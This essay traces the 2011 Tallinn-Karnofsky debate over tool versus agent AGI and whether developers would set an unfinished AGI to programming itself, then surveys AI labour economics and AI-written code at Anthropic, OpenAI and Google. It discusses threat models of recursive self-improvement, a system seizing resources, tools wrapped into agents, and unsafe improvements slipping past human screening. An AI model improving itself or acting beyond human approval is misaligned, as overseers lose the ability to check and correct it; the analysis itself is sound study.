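# Using early AGI as a programmer: the pull of scarce talent and the limits developers would set

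## The 2011 exchange between Jaan Tallinn and Holden Karnofsky

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work, including programming, at or above human level. Building one takes programmers, and at some stage the unfinished system may write code well enough to help. Its developers would then have to decide whether to use it and how much to let it do on its own. In May and June 2011, long before any AI system could do such work, Jaan Tallinn and Holden Karnofsky disagreed about what developers in that position would do.

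Tallinn was a programmer who had co-founded Skype, the internet telephone company. He was also a major donor to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research group that worked on "Friendly AI", the problem of making sure a very capable AI acts in ways that are good for people. Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, and was trying to judge whether the Institute's work had any value.

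Programming ability mattered to that judgement because of a scenario both men called a "hard takeoff", the overnight appearance of a machine far more intelligent than any person. In the version that most concerned the Institute, an AI rewrites its own source code, the new version is better at rewriting code, and the cycle repeats. This is a form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors. If the first AGI only made suggestions to people and never entered such a cycle, much of the Institute's research would not apply. Karnofsky thought this was the more likely outcome. Tallinn thought nobody could count on it, partly because software teams ordinarily want more programmers.

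A few present-day software terms make the dispute easier to follow. A coding agent is an AI system that writes, edits and runs code over many steps towards a set goal. Programmers at a software company keep their work in a shared codebase. Someone proposes a change, a colleague or another program checks it (code review), and the company then "merges" it, or accepts it into the codebase. Early chatbots produced short snippets that people copied into their files by hand. Coding agents do much more. By Anthropic's own count in *When AI builds itself*, its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026.

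### An AGI that works like Google Maps

The exchange began with a phone call on 10 May 2011. Dario Amodei, who shared some of Karnofsky's doubts about the Institute, also took part. Karnofsky and Tallinn both edited a paraphrased transcript of the call, which GiveWell later published with six weeks of emails. The collection takes the title of its first item, Karnofsky and Tallinn's *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (2011).

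On the call, Tallinn put the chance of people dying in an AGI disaster "in double digits" and compared the Institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei doubted the comparison. He found the concepts of friendly and unfriendly AI so vague that they might not apply to whatever actually happened. Karnofsky then objected that if people could design a computer to calculate how the world would look after different actions, they could design it to report the result and leave the acting to them. This objection shaped the rest of the correspondence. Tallinn answered that the calculation itself would have to be safe. He said a powerful enough system might seize resources to work out an answer, for example by turning the entire planet into computing hardware, and that it would be very hard to rule out side effects in a system that could inspect and rewrite its own code. Karnofsky saw this as one more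 assumption that the Institute's supporters had to make.

Over the next few days they tried to work out what a reporting system could do. Karnofsky used arithmetic as his model. Computers overtook people at sums almost as soon as people knew how to program them to do sums, and they did so without rewriting their own code. He suggested that a good enough method for turning data into predictions might have the same history. Tallinn replied on 13 May with three possibilities. The system may be unable to foresee the effects of changes to its own code, in which case it is no more powerful than its makers and there is no takeoff. It may foresee them and make the changes, which is the classic self-improvement loop. Or it may be able to improve itself but not do so. He thought this last kind of system was unstable, because anyone could connect it to a trivial "master" program that kept requesting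 improvements and carried them out. Two days later he added that he thought the self-improvement loop was more likely, since a superintelligent program is easier to build if its early versions help to develop the later ones. This was an outline of the argument about AGI as a programmer, which he put in terms of talent five weeks later.

Karnofsky answered with an analogy. Someone who uses Google Maps enters a destination, looks at the route, changes the constraints if the route is unsuitable, and drives. The program does not drive the car. He pictured an AGI on this plan, which the two men came to call "Google Maps AGI", or GMAGI, and on 18 May he wrote it out as a few lines of pseudocode, an informal sketch of a program. The program first turns the user's request into a utility function U, a rule that gives every outcome a score. It then runs through a fixed list A of possible actions. For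 each action a it uses a fixed body of data D to predict the outcome, f(a, D), and it keeps the action whose predicted outcome scores highest:

a* = argmax over a in A of U(f(a, D))

The last line of the program reports a* to the user and displays the likely consequences. Karnofsky thought that only the prediction function f needed abilities beyond those of existing people and computers. Tallinn replied that f was the very part that worried him. He later described f as a rug under which they were sweeping every potential problem, because they had defined the system as an AGI and then treated its most powerful part as a harmless calculation.

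That final line separates what Karnofsky later called a tool from an agent. A tool calculates the best action and shows it to a person, who may use it or discard it, while an agent carries the action out itself. He set out the distinction in a 2012 critique of the Institute, and a forum post, *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), reproduces the passage. He argued that programmers can leave out the executing step wherever they can separate it from the calculating step, as they can in practically all software to date. A later essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, credits him with apparently introducing the idea of tool AI in his discussion with Tallinn. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's best-known researcher, responded to the idea in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012).

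The distinction concerns what a program does with its answer. Code is a kind of answer, so a tool in Karnofsky's sense could write an entire program, provided that a person then decided whether to run it.

### Compilers, idle time and the lowest-hanging fruit

Tallinn's best-known evidence for self-improvement came from everyday software practice. A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into instructions that a machine can execute. The compiler has source code of its own, and its developers can use the existing version to translate the code for the next one. In his email of 17 May, Tallinn suggested that early iterations of a would-be AGI would be valuable in their own development in much the same way. He took up a remark by Karnofsky or Amodei (he could not remember which) that teams of people and machines are the most powerful problem-solvers, and he attributed the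 teams' power to machines being different from people.

The compiler comparison shows that programmers see nothing odd in turning a tool on itself, but it is much weaker evidence about autonomy. People write the new compiler's source code, and the old compiler translates it according to the rules of the programming language, without deciding what the new one should do. Karnofsky's reply the next day addressed this gap. He agreed that developers would build tools along the way and work with them, but he could not see how a computer less intelligent than a human could modify its own code, all alone, until it became more intelligent than one. A chess program can learn by trial and error because its programmers can simulate chess perfectly, but he thought a program learning general intelligence this way would need a perfect simulation of the real world.

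On 25 May Tallinn came back with four questions. He first asked whether GMAGI would need a complete question-answering system inside it, and Karnofsky replied that he had thought of GMAGI as a form of such a system. Tallinn's other three questions bear more closely on what developers would do:

- Would it be easy to turn GMAGI into an agent by adding a loop that used its predictions to pursue a goal? Karnofsky answered, "Probably though not definitely."
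- Would a developer with no concern for safety find that asking the system to improve its own source code was by far the lowest-hanging fruit? Karnofsky answered, "Probably not."
- Would competition between groups put enormous strategic pressure on each of them to improve its system's predictions, to cut the time it stood unused while it waited for a human, and to sabotage the others? Karnofsky answered yes, but did not think it very relevant.

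Karnofsky gave two reasons for doubting that self-modification was low-hanging fruit. First, evolution had shaped human prediction by trial and error over millions of years. A machine without access to any such process might be able to cure every disease and still be unable to determine whether a change to its own algorithm was an improvement in every domain. Second, the owner of a GMAGI would want medical advances or superweapons at once, and would first see whether the system could deliver them without modifying itself. He also thought that the first reckless owner to switch on such a machine would probably beat any rivals, with or without self-modification.

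Karnofsky did not separately answer the point about the time a system spends waiting for people, although it bears directly on his proposal. A system that reports and then waits for a decision does nothing while a person reads the report, and the more capable the system is, the more work its owner loses during that wait.

Tallinn had come to suspect that GMAGI looked safe only because Karnofsky had tacitly assumed it was bad at something, perhaps programming. Karnofsky denied this on 15 June. He wrote that the main difficulty in improving an AGI's code was finding a better prediction algorithm, not programming skill, and that even if the system could usefully reprogram itself, its owner might choose not to let it. Tallinn accepted the correction and from then on treated GMAGI as a full AGI, better than the best human teams at every intellectual task, "including programming itself".

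### Point 7 and Karnofsky's reply

Tallinn's email of 21 June made nine numbered points. In the sixth, he argued that an AGI might take up programming of its own accord, since the possibility of reprogramming itself would obviously occur to a system at or above human level. In the seventh, he argued that even if somebody proved that an AGI was unlikely to engage in programming, one would still need to be confident that its creators would not "tap into the fledgling AGI as programmer resource". He found it "rather plausible" that AGI teams would try to devise ways of doing so, because software teams are always looking for programming talent. He guessed that he and Karnofsky pictured the work differently. Tallinn expected a drawn-out, iterative process, typical of complex software projects, and thought it unlikely that anyone would simply design an algorithm, type it in and press a key.

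With the steps that he left unstated, and the one he carried over from his compiler email, the argument runs as follows:

1. An AGI project is a long and iterative software project, so an unfinished system exists while much of the programming remains to do.
2. The unfinished system can already do some useful programming.
3. Software teams are always looking for programming talent.
4. A machine has different abilities from people, so it can add something that the human staff lack.
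5. It is therefore rather plausible that an AGI team would look for ways to use its unfinished system as a programmer.
6. A proof that an AGI would not take up programming by itself tells us nothing about whether its developers would set it to programming.
7. Therefore, even with such a proof, nobody could be confident that the AGI would do no programming.

Premise 2 needs the most scrutiny. Tallinn had stipulated that the finished AGI could program, but the argument is about a "fledgling" AGI and holds only if it can program usefully before the project is complete. The other premises are fairly modest claims about how software teams behave.

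Tallinn is plainly asking what would justify an assurance that developers will not use an unfinished AGI. He does not claim that they certainly will use it, or that they will give it a free hand. At the crucial point he loosely writes "we should be confident" where the sense requires "we would need to be confident", but the same email opens with a request to discuss probabilities instead of guarantees. To answer him, Karnofsky had to show either that such use was very improbable or that it would do no harm.

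He took the second course the same day. "I would bet that development teams would tap into budding AGI," he wrote, in whatever ways were clearly safe. A team might ask the system for ways to improve itself and consider the suggestions, as a driver considers a suggested route. Or it might build specialised systems to repeatedly improve particular parts of the process. He did not think a team was likely to give the AGI an open-ended task with full authority to intervene in the world, and he thought the Institute's research would be necessary only for a task like that.

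This is the first of two claims in his position, and it concerns developers' caution. The second concerns their incentives. He argued in May, and again on 22 June, that an AGI capable of improving itself is probably already powerful enough to be useful without doing so, and that a team that owned one would therefore gain little from the risky step. On 15 June he had imagined himself as the owner, afraid to let the machine reprogram itself and fairly sure of at least a week's lead over everyone else. He considered that plenty of time to build an insurmountable advantage by other means.

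Both men expected developers to use AI to build AI, and Karnofsky conceded step 5 outright on that point. They disagreed about how much freedom developers would give the system. Karnofsky predicted bounded use, in which people fix the task, the permitted actions and the test for accepting the result in advance. Tallinn saw no grounds for confidence that developers would stop there and not move to open-ended use, in which the system chooses its own steps and may act on real systems without approval of each step.

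Even the bounded uses cover a wide range. When a team asks for improvements and considers them, a person evaluates every proposal before it takes effect, much as in code review. Karnofsky's improvement loops, however, may take many steps without human review, in which case their safety depends on how narrow a part they work on and on the measure of success that people have set. In his 2012 critique, he went further and allowed that developers could use a tool-AGI in a powerful self-improvement process, as long as the process ended after a set number of rounds or at a set level of intelligence and produced a new tool.

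Karnofsky's main evidence that developers would be cautious was the history of software. He wrote that pretty much all software makes predictions and suggestions, and that people do not connect it to anything that acts until they are very confident that this is safe. Readers who commented on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* cited aircraft autopilots, high-frequency trading algorithms, and scripts that monitor servers and send messages as counterexamples. These programs act without asking anyone each time, and people adopted them because they are fast and capable. The examples refute the idea that software stays in tool mode, but they are weaker evidence against the claim about caution, since an autopilot is also a case of people handing over control of a well-understood task. A reader of the published exchange raised an objection that is harder to answer in the comments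 on *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn* (2011), asking whether people would be able to screen out unsafe improvements at all. If they cannot, asking the system for improvements and considering them is not clearly safe, and a team could follow Karnofsky's rule in good faith and still adopt an unsafe improvement.

The claim about incentives also has a gap. It concerns an AGI that can already design decisive technologies, and the owner of such a machine may have better uses for it than improving its code. But Tallinn's seventh point was about an unfinished system. If a system programs competently but cannot yet cure diseases or design weapons, its owner does not have those other uses for it, and programming may be the most valuable thing it does. Karnofsky had argued on 15 May that a computer able to write an AGI better than a human can is probably an AGI already. That may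 be true, but a team short of programmers only needs a machine that can take over part of its staff's work, not one that surpasses them. The claim also assumes a week's lead, which the owner would not have if rivals were close behind.

The two men never settled the matter. On 22 June Tallinn set the programming question aside as auxiliary to focus on whether GMAGI was likely at all. Two days later he summarized Karnofsky as at least 99% confident that, barring catastrophes, the first AGI would be a GMAGI, it would have no side effects, and nobody would use it to create an AGI of another class. Tallinn put the probability of that combination below 10%, and probably below 1%. Karnofsky replied that the summary was not exactly his position but might be close enough. He added that he thought narrower AI systems would most likely make the Institute's work irrelevant before any AGI appeared. When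 GiveWell published the exchange, Karnofsky attributed the disagreement to philosophy and to "social science-type intuitions", including those about how people would be likely to use a particular sort of AI.

An intuition about how people will use a technology is a prediction, however, and evidence can bear on it. The dispute over AGI as a programmer turns on these factual questions:

- Does an AI system become a useful programmer well before it is generally intelligent?
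- How much do AI developers want additional programming labour, and how much of it do they take from their own systems?
- Does that labour make the next system arrive much sooner, or do slow experiments and other obstacles hold development back?
- Can people tell safe uses from unsafe ones, and can they check a system's proposals as fast as it makes them?
- Do developers keep to their limits when the limits cost them time and competitors are close?
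- Does a capable system stay within the limits that its developers set?

Events have supported Tallinn on the first point. Anthropic reports that Claude writes most of its merged code and, in the same account, that Claude still lags far behind people in the judgement needed to choose goals. Karnofsky's narrower claim, that the ability to complete self-improvement without human help will come with AGI or after it, is still open.

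All three participants in the phone call later had ties to Anthropic. Tallinn led its $124 million Series A funding round, which Anthropic (2021) announced that May, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists Amodei as chief executive and co-founder. Karnofsky joined the staff in January 2025 to work on the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's protocols for managing the risks of powerful models, as Mathews and Goldman reported in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband to work on the company's AI* (2025).

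## Why AI developers compete for programmers

Tallinn's prediction leaned on his remark that software teams are always looking for talent. Taken literally, the remark is too strong. A company that could hire as many good programmers as it liked at the going rate would sooner or later have enough of them. Economists locate that point with a simple rule: a firm gains from hiring one more programmer while the value that the person adds exceeds their pay plus the cost of finding and training them. Spreading the one-off costs over the years that the person stays gives

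V > w + (F + T) / L

Here V is the value the new programmer adds in a year, w is a year's pay, F is the cost of the search, T is the cost of training and L is the number of years the person stays. If a company spends $60,000 on the search and $90,000 on training, and the programmer leaves after three years, they must add $50,000 a year more than their pay for the company to break even.

V is the value of the next person hired, which can be very different from the average value of the current team. It normally falls as a team grows, because managers fill the most valuable jobs first, and the firm should stop hiring once V no longer exceeds the right-hand side. A team may never stop looking because its work is growing so fast that V keeps rising, because its people keep leaving, or because it is willing to pay the current price but can't find anybody suitable. All three applied to the leading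 AI developers in 2025 and 2026, and the lack of suitable people was the most unusual.

### A labour market of one or two thousand people

AI companies compete hardest for people who have already built a foundation model, the large general-purpose model behind products like ChatGPT or Claude. In the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo's article on the contest for AI researchers, *스케일AI에 143억달러·팡에 2억달러 이상…기업 인수급 AI 인재 쟁탈전*, the head of AI recruiting at a specialist agency estimated that 1,000 people worldwide, or 2,000 at most, can build such a model and bring it into real use. His figure is a guess, and recruiters benefit when clients believe talent is scarce.

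The newspaper's explanation for the shortage is more persuasive than its number. A team that trains a large model learns which data to throw away, which promising experiments led nowhere and what to change next time. Papers and code convey only part of this, and the rest stays with the people who ran the experiments. In the hiring rule's terms, a company can't simply pay T to turn a capable outsider into one of these people. It has to let the outsider learn from the company's own expensive failures, or hire someone who learned at a competitor. Laboratories therefore usually hire these people from each other, and the bidding can push pay towards the full value of the person's work.

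The shortage is milder among AI workers below the top level. Segye Ilbo cites a forecast by the consulting firm Bain & Company that American employers will want more than 1.3 million AI workers in 2027 and find fewer than 645,000. Ordinary training can narrow a gap like this within a few years. It does much less to relieve the shortage of people who have worked on several generations of large models, because only a handful of companies train such models.

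### Brooks's law

Extra programmers also get in each other's way. Fred Brooks, who had managed development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding manpower to a late software project makes it later. He admitted he was oversimplifying, but his reasons still hold. Newcomers need instruction from the people who are busiest, some tasks can't be divided, and the number of pairs who might need to talk grows much faster than the team. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a team of ten has 45 and a team of fifty has 1,225.

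A toy calculation shows how this affects V. Suppose everyone works 480 minutes a day and each pair uses ten minutes of the team's time keeping each other informed. A newcomer to a team of n people adds 480 minutes but takes up 10n minutes of the team's time, so a team of 48 gains nothing from a forty-ninth member. Real companies avoid this by dividing the work so that most pairs never need to talk.

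Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, argued in July 2025 that frontier AI research can't be divided in this way. He told investors that hundreds or thousands of people can share the work of improving Facebook or Instagram, but that research on superintelligence needs the smallest group that can hold the whole system in their heads. He was defending a very costly hiring campaign at the time. If he is right, though, Tallinn's premise needs rewording, because a frontier team has a limited number of places and wants better people in them, not always more programmers. This helps to explain why pay for a few individuals has risen so far.

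### Offers, accounts and a share prospectus

Meta's recruiting campaign began in June 2025, when Zuckerberg started contacting researchers himself. On 12 June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang moved to Meta with some of his staff to run a new superintelligence laboratory. By the end of the month, according to Segye Ilbo, Meta had also recruited the three researchers who set up OpenAI's Zurich office and several of their OpenAI colleagues from outside that office. In July it reportedly offered more than $200 million over several years to Ruoming Pang, who led the team that built Apple's foundation models. Pang accepted, and at least three members of his team followed him, a serious loss for a team of only 50 to 60 people.

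The best-known figure from that summer, a $100 million signing bonus, is also one of the least certain. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed that Meta had offered some of his employees bonuses of that size and even larger annual pay. Meta's side said it was an exaggeration to treat such sums as normal terms, and Lucas Beyer, one of the Zurich researchers, denied receiving a bonus that large. The Spanish technology site Xataka noted that, by Altman's own account, nobody had yet accepted. Neither side was neutral, since Altman was trying to keep his staff and Meta had its own reasons to play the sums down.

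Company accounts are better evidence than claims about offers. OpenAI's British subsidiary had an average of 110 employees in 2025. According to Xataka's summary of its accounts, it spent more than £87 million on their pay, £168 million on shares for them and £2.8 million on pensions and benefits. That is about £2.3 million per employee, 109% more than in 2024 and almost 60 times the median full-time salary in the United Kingdom. The London office also employs people in sales, marketing and government affairs, who presumably earn much less than the researchers. Xataka attributes the increase to Meta's recruiting, which probably contributed, but about two-thirds of the total was stock, so a rise in the value of OpenAI's shares could have had the same effect.

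Salaries look far less extraordinary when stock is excluded. In July 2025, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Annual Revenue Reportedly Reaches $4 Billion* cited Business Insider's figures from American visa filings. OpenAI was paying 29 technical employees between $200,000 and $530,000 a year, and Anthropic was paying 14 of its own between $300,000 and $690,000.

The fullest figures come from Anthropic's preparations for its stock market listing. The company filed its prospectus with the American securities regulator on 26 October 2026, and a week later filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which added third-quarter results. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, put personnel costs for that quarter at $1.711 billion, including about $1.1 billion in stock. They were $489 million in the same quarter a year earlier.

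The workforce grew almost as quickly. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* gives roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026. Headcount rose by about 170% in the year to 30 September 2026. Together with the 3.5-fold rise in personnel costs, this implies that spending per employee rose by about 30% over the year. The article also describes stock awards as a key recruiting tool.

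Those awards can also make it easier for people to leave. At the offer price of $83 a share, the outstanding options and stock units were worth about $232.5 billion, or nearly $44 million per employee, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (2026). That average doesn't subtract what employees must pay to exercise their options or show how the awards are distributed. Unvested stock gives employees a reason to stay, but someone who can already sell several million dollars' worth no longer needs the job. KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic's prospectus lists the loss of key staff as a risk.

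Companies pay so much for programmers and researchers partly because the machines these employees use are so expensive. Anthropic spent $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the same quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). That was nearly six times its personnel costs. An engineer who cut computing and infrastructure spending by 1% would save $100 million a quarter, about as much as Anthropic spends on 310 average employees. Few engineers have such an effect, but the possibility raises V for those who might.

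Anthropic also had the money to hire. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, the company held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June. That would cover about nineteen years of personnel costs at the third quarter's rate, although the company has also promised far larger sums to its computing suppliers.

### What changes when the programmer is a program

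A coding agent removes most of the one-off costs of hiring. A company that has trained its own model does not have to search for it, outbid a competitor or wait out a notice period. Somebody has to give the agent access to the codebase and write down how the company does things, but every later copy can start from the same instructions. The company can also go from running a hundred copies to running none within a day.

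This brings the decision down from the level of a career to that of a single task. Using an agent on a task pays when

p × V > c + s

where p is the probability that the agent succeeds, V is now the value of the completed task, c is the inference cost (the cost of the computing used when a trained model runs) and s is the cost of supervision, meaning the time people spend explaining the task, correcting the agent and checking the result. The company pays c and s whether or not the attempt succeeds. A fuller version would also subtract the expected damage from bad work that nobody catches.

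Anthropic's figures suggest that an employee's time costs roughly $5,100 a day, or $640 an hour ($1.711 billion divided by 5,300 employees and about 63 working days in a quarter). A programming task that takes an employee four hours would therefore cost about $2,550. If the task is worth that amount, and an agent attempts it with $100 of computing and an hour of supervision by an employee, the attempt costs $740 and pays if the agent succeeds more than 29% of the time. If supervision takes three hours, the cost rises to about $2,020 and the agent has to succeed 79% of the time. Doubling the price of the computing would raise the threshold in the one-hour case only from 29% to 33%.

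At these rates of pay, the staff time an agent takes up matters far more than its running cost. Agents still need substantial human help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks done by the company's agents had needed at least one human intervention. It did not report how long the interventions took. By the arithmetic above, a two-hour rescue counts far more against using the agent than a one-minute correction does.

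Copying helps most when results are easy to check. Suppose one attempt succeeds only 30% of the time, which is barely enough to cover its cost in the first example. If four copies try the same task independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. If an automatic test can pick out a correct result, supervision still takes one hour, so the four attempts would cost $1,040 for an expected value of about $1,940. A manager would not normally give four employees the same job and discard three of the results. The calculation is optimistic because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and many tasks have no such test.

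Agents also make it worthwhile to do jobs that nobody would have hired a person for. A repair worth $500 does not justify half a day of an employee's time. An agent that uses $50 of computing and ten minutes of supervision costs about $156, so the repair is worth trying even with a 50% chance of success. Some of the work that agents do therefore does not replace a human programmer's work.

Agents may weaken Brooks's law as well, since newcomers can ask an agent instead of a busy colleague. OpenAI reported that attendance fell during 2026 at the office hours several of its teams had held to help researchers with failing experiments. One team stopped its sessions and spent the time improving its systems. Posts to one of the main internal channels for technical help also declined. The company called its employees' reports anecdotal, and attendance can fall for other reasons, but experienced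 engineers who answer fewer routine questions have more time for work that only they can do.

### Six hundred dollars against five thousand

OpenAI has published how much inference its own researchers use. In mid-August 2026, the median member of its research organisation, ranked by agent usage, was using more than $600 of inference a day, and the person at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. The median had been only $14 a day in late March, according to Tunguz (2026), an investor who read the values off OpenAI's chart. Fortune (2026) called OpenAI's post an unusually detailed picture of automation inside one of the leading companies. The others have no comparable public series.

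| Daily amount per person | US dollars | Based on figures from |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's personnel cost, including stock | about 5,100 | Hale |
| Anthropic's personnel cost, without stock | about 1,800 | Hale |
| Inference, median OpenAI researcher | over 600 | OpenAI |
| Inference, OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile | over 7,000 | OpenAI |

If a researcher's day is worth what it costs, the median user's $600 of inference pays for itself once it raises the value of that day by about 12%, after allowing for the time the researcher spends supervising the agents. For the heaviest users, who spend $7,000, the agents have to more than double that value. These amounts don't show whether the spending is worthwhile, because people with generous budgets can waste computing.

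The comparison also sets one company's staff costs against another company's computing costs. OpenAI's British accounts allow a rough check within the same company. The average London employee cost about £2.3 million in 2025, or around £9,100 ($12,000) per working day. Even the 90th-percentile researcher used less than that in inference. But the accounts cover a single office in the previous year, and neither set of figures isolates programmers. By "researcher", OpenAI means anyone in its research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. Anthropic's 5,300 employees include sales and administrative staff. That was the headcount on the last day of a quarter of fast growth, so dividing by it slightly understates the cost per person.

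The inference figures use API prices, the rates OpenAI charges outside customers for access to its models. Running those models presumably costs OpenAI less. But a chip that serves a researcher cannot serve a customer at the same time, so when computing is scarce, the price a customer would have paid is a fair measure of what the company gives up. Computing was scarce enough at Anthropic in the third quarter that the company took on $5 billion of short-term capacity at well above its usual rates.

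Stock awards distort the pay figure more. Without them, Anthropic's cost per employee falls to about $1,800 a day, and the median OpenAI researcher's inference comes to a third of that. Yet even the $5,100 figure, which includes stock awards, leaves out many of them. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) found that a listing on 30 June would have added $2.9 billion of cumulative expense for restricted stock units, which are shares that employees receive after meeting set conditions. At that date, a further $23.7 billion of expense on these units remained to be recognised over an average of about 2.1 years. Spread evenly, this would be about $2.8 billion a quarter, more than all the personnel costs that Anthropic reported for the third quarter. An employee's day therefore probably costs well over $5,100, which makes agents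 look even cheaper by comparison.

### Hiring continues

Anthropic has kept hiring people even though agents are much cheaper than employees. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, at the end of a year in which headcount grew by about 170%. Personnel costs fell by 8% between the second and third quarters, but stock accounts for most of those costs and can change for reasons unrelated to hiring.

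Agents may nevertheless have reduced the number of people Anthropic needed. Its revenue grew by about 1,200% over twelve months, much faster than headcount, and Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) gives revenue per employee as $6.6 million, up from $1.4 million a year earlier. Anthropic presents this as a sign that its staff have become more productive. But revenue per employee also rises when customers buy more of an existing product, and nobody knows how many people the company would have hired without Claude. The figures do show that Anthropic still seeks human workers, even though it reports using so much AI labour.

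Although agents that take over routine coding make programmers who offer only that less valuable, they raise the value of programmers who can decide what the agents should build and recognise when they have built it badly. Those programmers' decisions now direct much more work, so a company will keep bidding for them, while it may lose interest in people who offer only routine coding.

Employment among young software developers fits that pattern. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the number of employed US developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since 2024, but it found no large-scale job losses in overall employment data. A third of the organisations surveyed expected AI to reduce their workforce in the coming year, and they expected software engineering to be among the functions cut most. Almost half expected little or no change.

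According to the explanation that gives AI the main role, employers have little reason to train beginners once an agent can do their work. Beginners usually start on small, clearly specified tasks, and agents are now good at many of these. Beginners also cost the most to train relative to what they first produce, and a competitor may hire them away after two or three years.

Software companies hired heavily while interest rates were low in 2020 and 2021, and many cut back after rates rose. That alone could reduce the number of young developers, because a company that stops recruiting but dismisses nobody will have fewer people in their early twenties within a few years. The concentration of losses among the youngest is therefore weaker evidence that AI is responsible than it first appears. Managers may also be hiring less because of what they expect agents to do soon, in which case AI is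 the cause even where no agent has yet replaced anyone. Stanford HAI found the effects concentrated in occupations exposed to AI, which somewhat favours the AI explanations. But software development is both highly exposed and one of the fields that had hired most freely, so it is hard to separate the effect of AI from that of higher interest rates.

Young programmers and the researchers whom Meta pursued are in almost separate labour markets. Unemployment among programmers does not refute Tallinn, because an AI company cannot hire a recent graduate to do the work of somebody who has trained several large models. It does change what the company gains from an unfinished AGI. The system can first take over the programming that is easiest to hire for, and the main benefit is that this frees hours for the few people who are hardest to replace. As it improves, it may begin to do some of their work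 too, which would benefit the company far more.

On thezvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the core of the company's business plan is "closing the loop", or achieving recursive self-improvement, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic also warns investors that models helping to build their successors could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. KSAT quotes a related warning that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" as models contribute to the company's research.

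## How much programming AI does inside AI companies

Tallinn expected an AGI team to look for ways to use its unfinished system as a programmer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now do this with systems that fall well short of AGI, sometimes before releasing them to the public. The recent gains in research speed at Anthropic came from unreleased models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and the newest of these models finished training in September or October 2026.

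It is harder to say how much of the work these systems do. Nearly all the figures come from the companies, and each company uses its own unit: lines of code, finished tasks, hours of running time or levels on a rating scale. These units can give very different impressions of the same workplace.

### From snippets to agents that direct agents

Anthropic divides its history by what programming work its staff could hand over to AI. Until 2023 they wrote their code themselves, as at any other technology company. From 2023 to 2025 they also pasted in snippets from chatbots. Coding agents then began editing files directly and sometimes writing whole files. By 2026 the agents were also running code and passing hours of work to other agents. One employee said that spring that they hadn't written any code for about five months.

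AI's ability to run code changed engineers' work more than its ability to write longer passages of code. When a chatbot can't run code, an engineer has to test each snippet, copy back any error message and ask again. An agent that runs its own code detects the error and tries again while the engineer does something else.

The chatbot was a tool in Karnofsky's terms, and that stage lasted about two years at Anthropic. People still decide what to ask for and review the results, but the AI now acts on each answer without a person stepping in first.

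When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs on Anthropic's computing cluster, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little more than some text about the problem. Claude worked through the running jobs, tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates it would normally have taken two to three days. Claude chose the method itself, and it was working on a live system that the company needed. Unless somebody approved each test, this was the kind of open-ended use that Karnofsky thought developers would avoid.

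### Lines of code

Anthropic's best-known figure, that Claude wrote over 80% of its merged code in May 2026, is a simple ratio:

share = lines attributed to Claude / all lines merged into production

Before February 2025, when Anthropic released an early version of its coding agent, Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic considers its figure conservative. The software that attributes lines to Claude misses some, and the total includes automatically generated code, which no person wrote either. The company's leaders have also given an estimate of 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code that never enter the production codebase. The figure of more than 90% that Financial Express reported for September concerns contributions to the codebase and may use yet another counting method, so it doesn't establish a rise of ten points in four months.

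Much of the code Claude writes is evidently additional, so a high share also doesn't mean that Claude has taken over 80% of the programming people used to do. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of it, the remaining 20% was still 1.6 times the engineer's entire daily output in 2024, though people may not have typed all of that remainder, given the gaps in attribution and the automatically generated code. Some of the additional code does jobs that had been left undone for years. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

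Google has published the longest run of figures. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* reports that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, first put the AI-generated share of the company's code at around 25% and later at more than 30%. On 22 April 2026 he said AI generated 75% of new code, up from 50% the previous autumn. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) adds that engineers approve the code.

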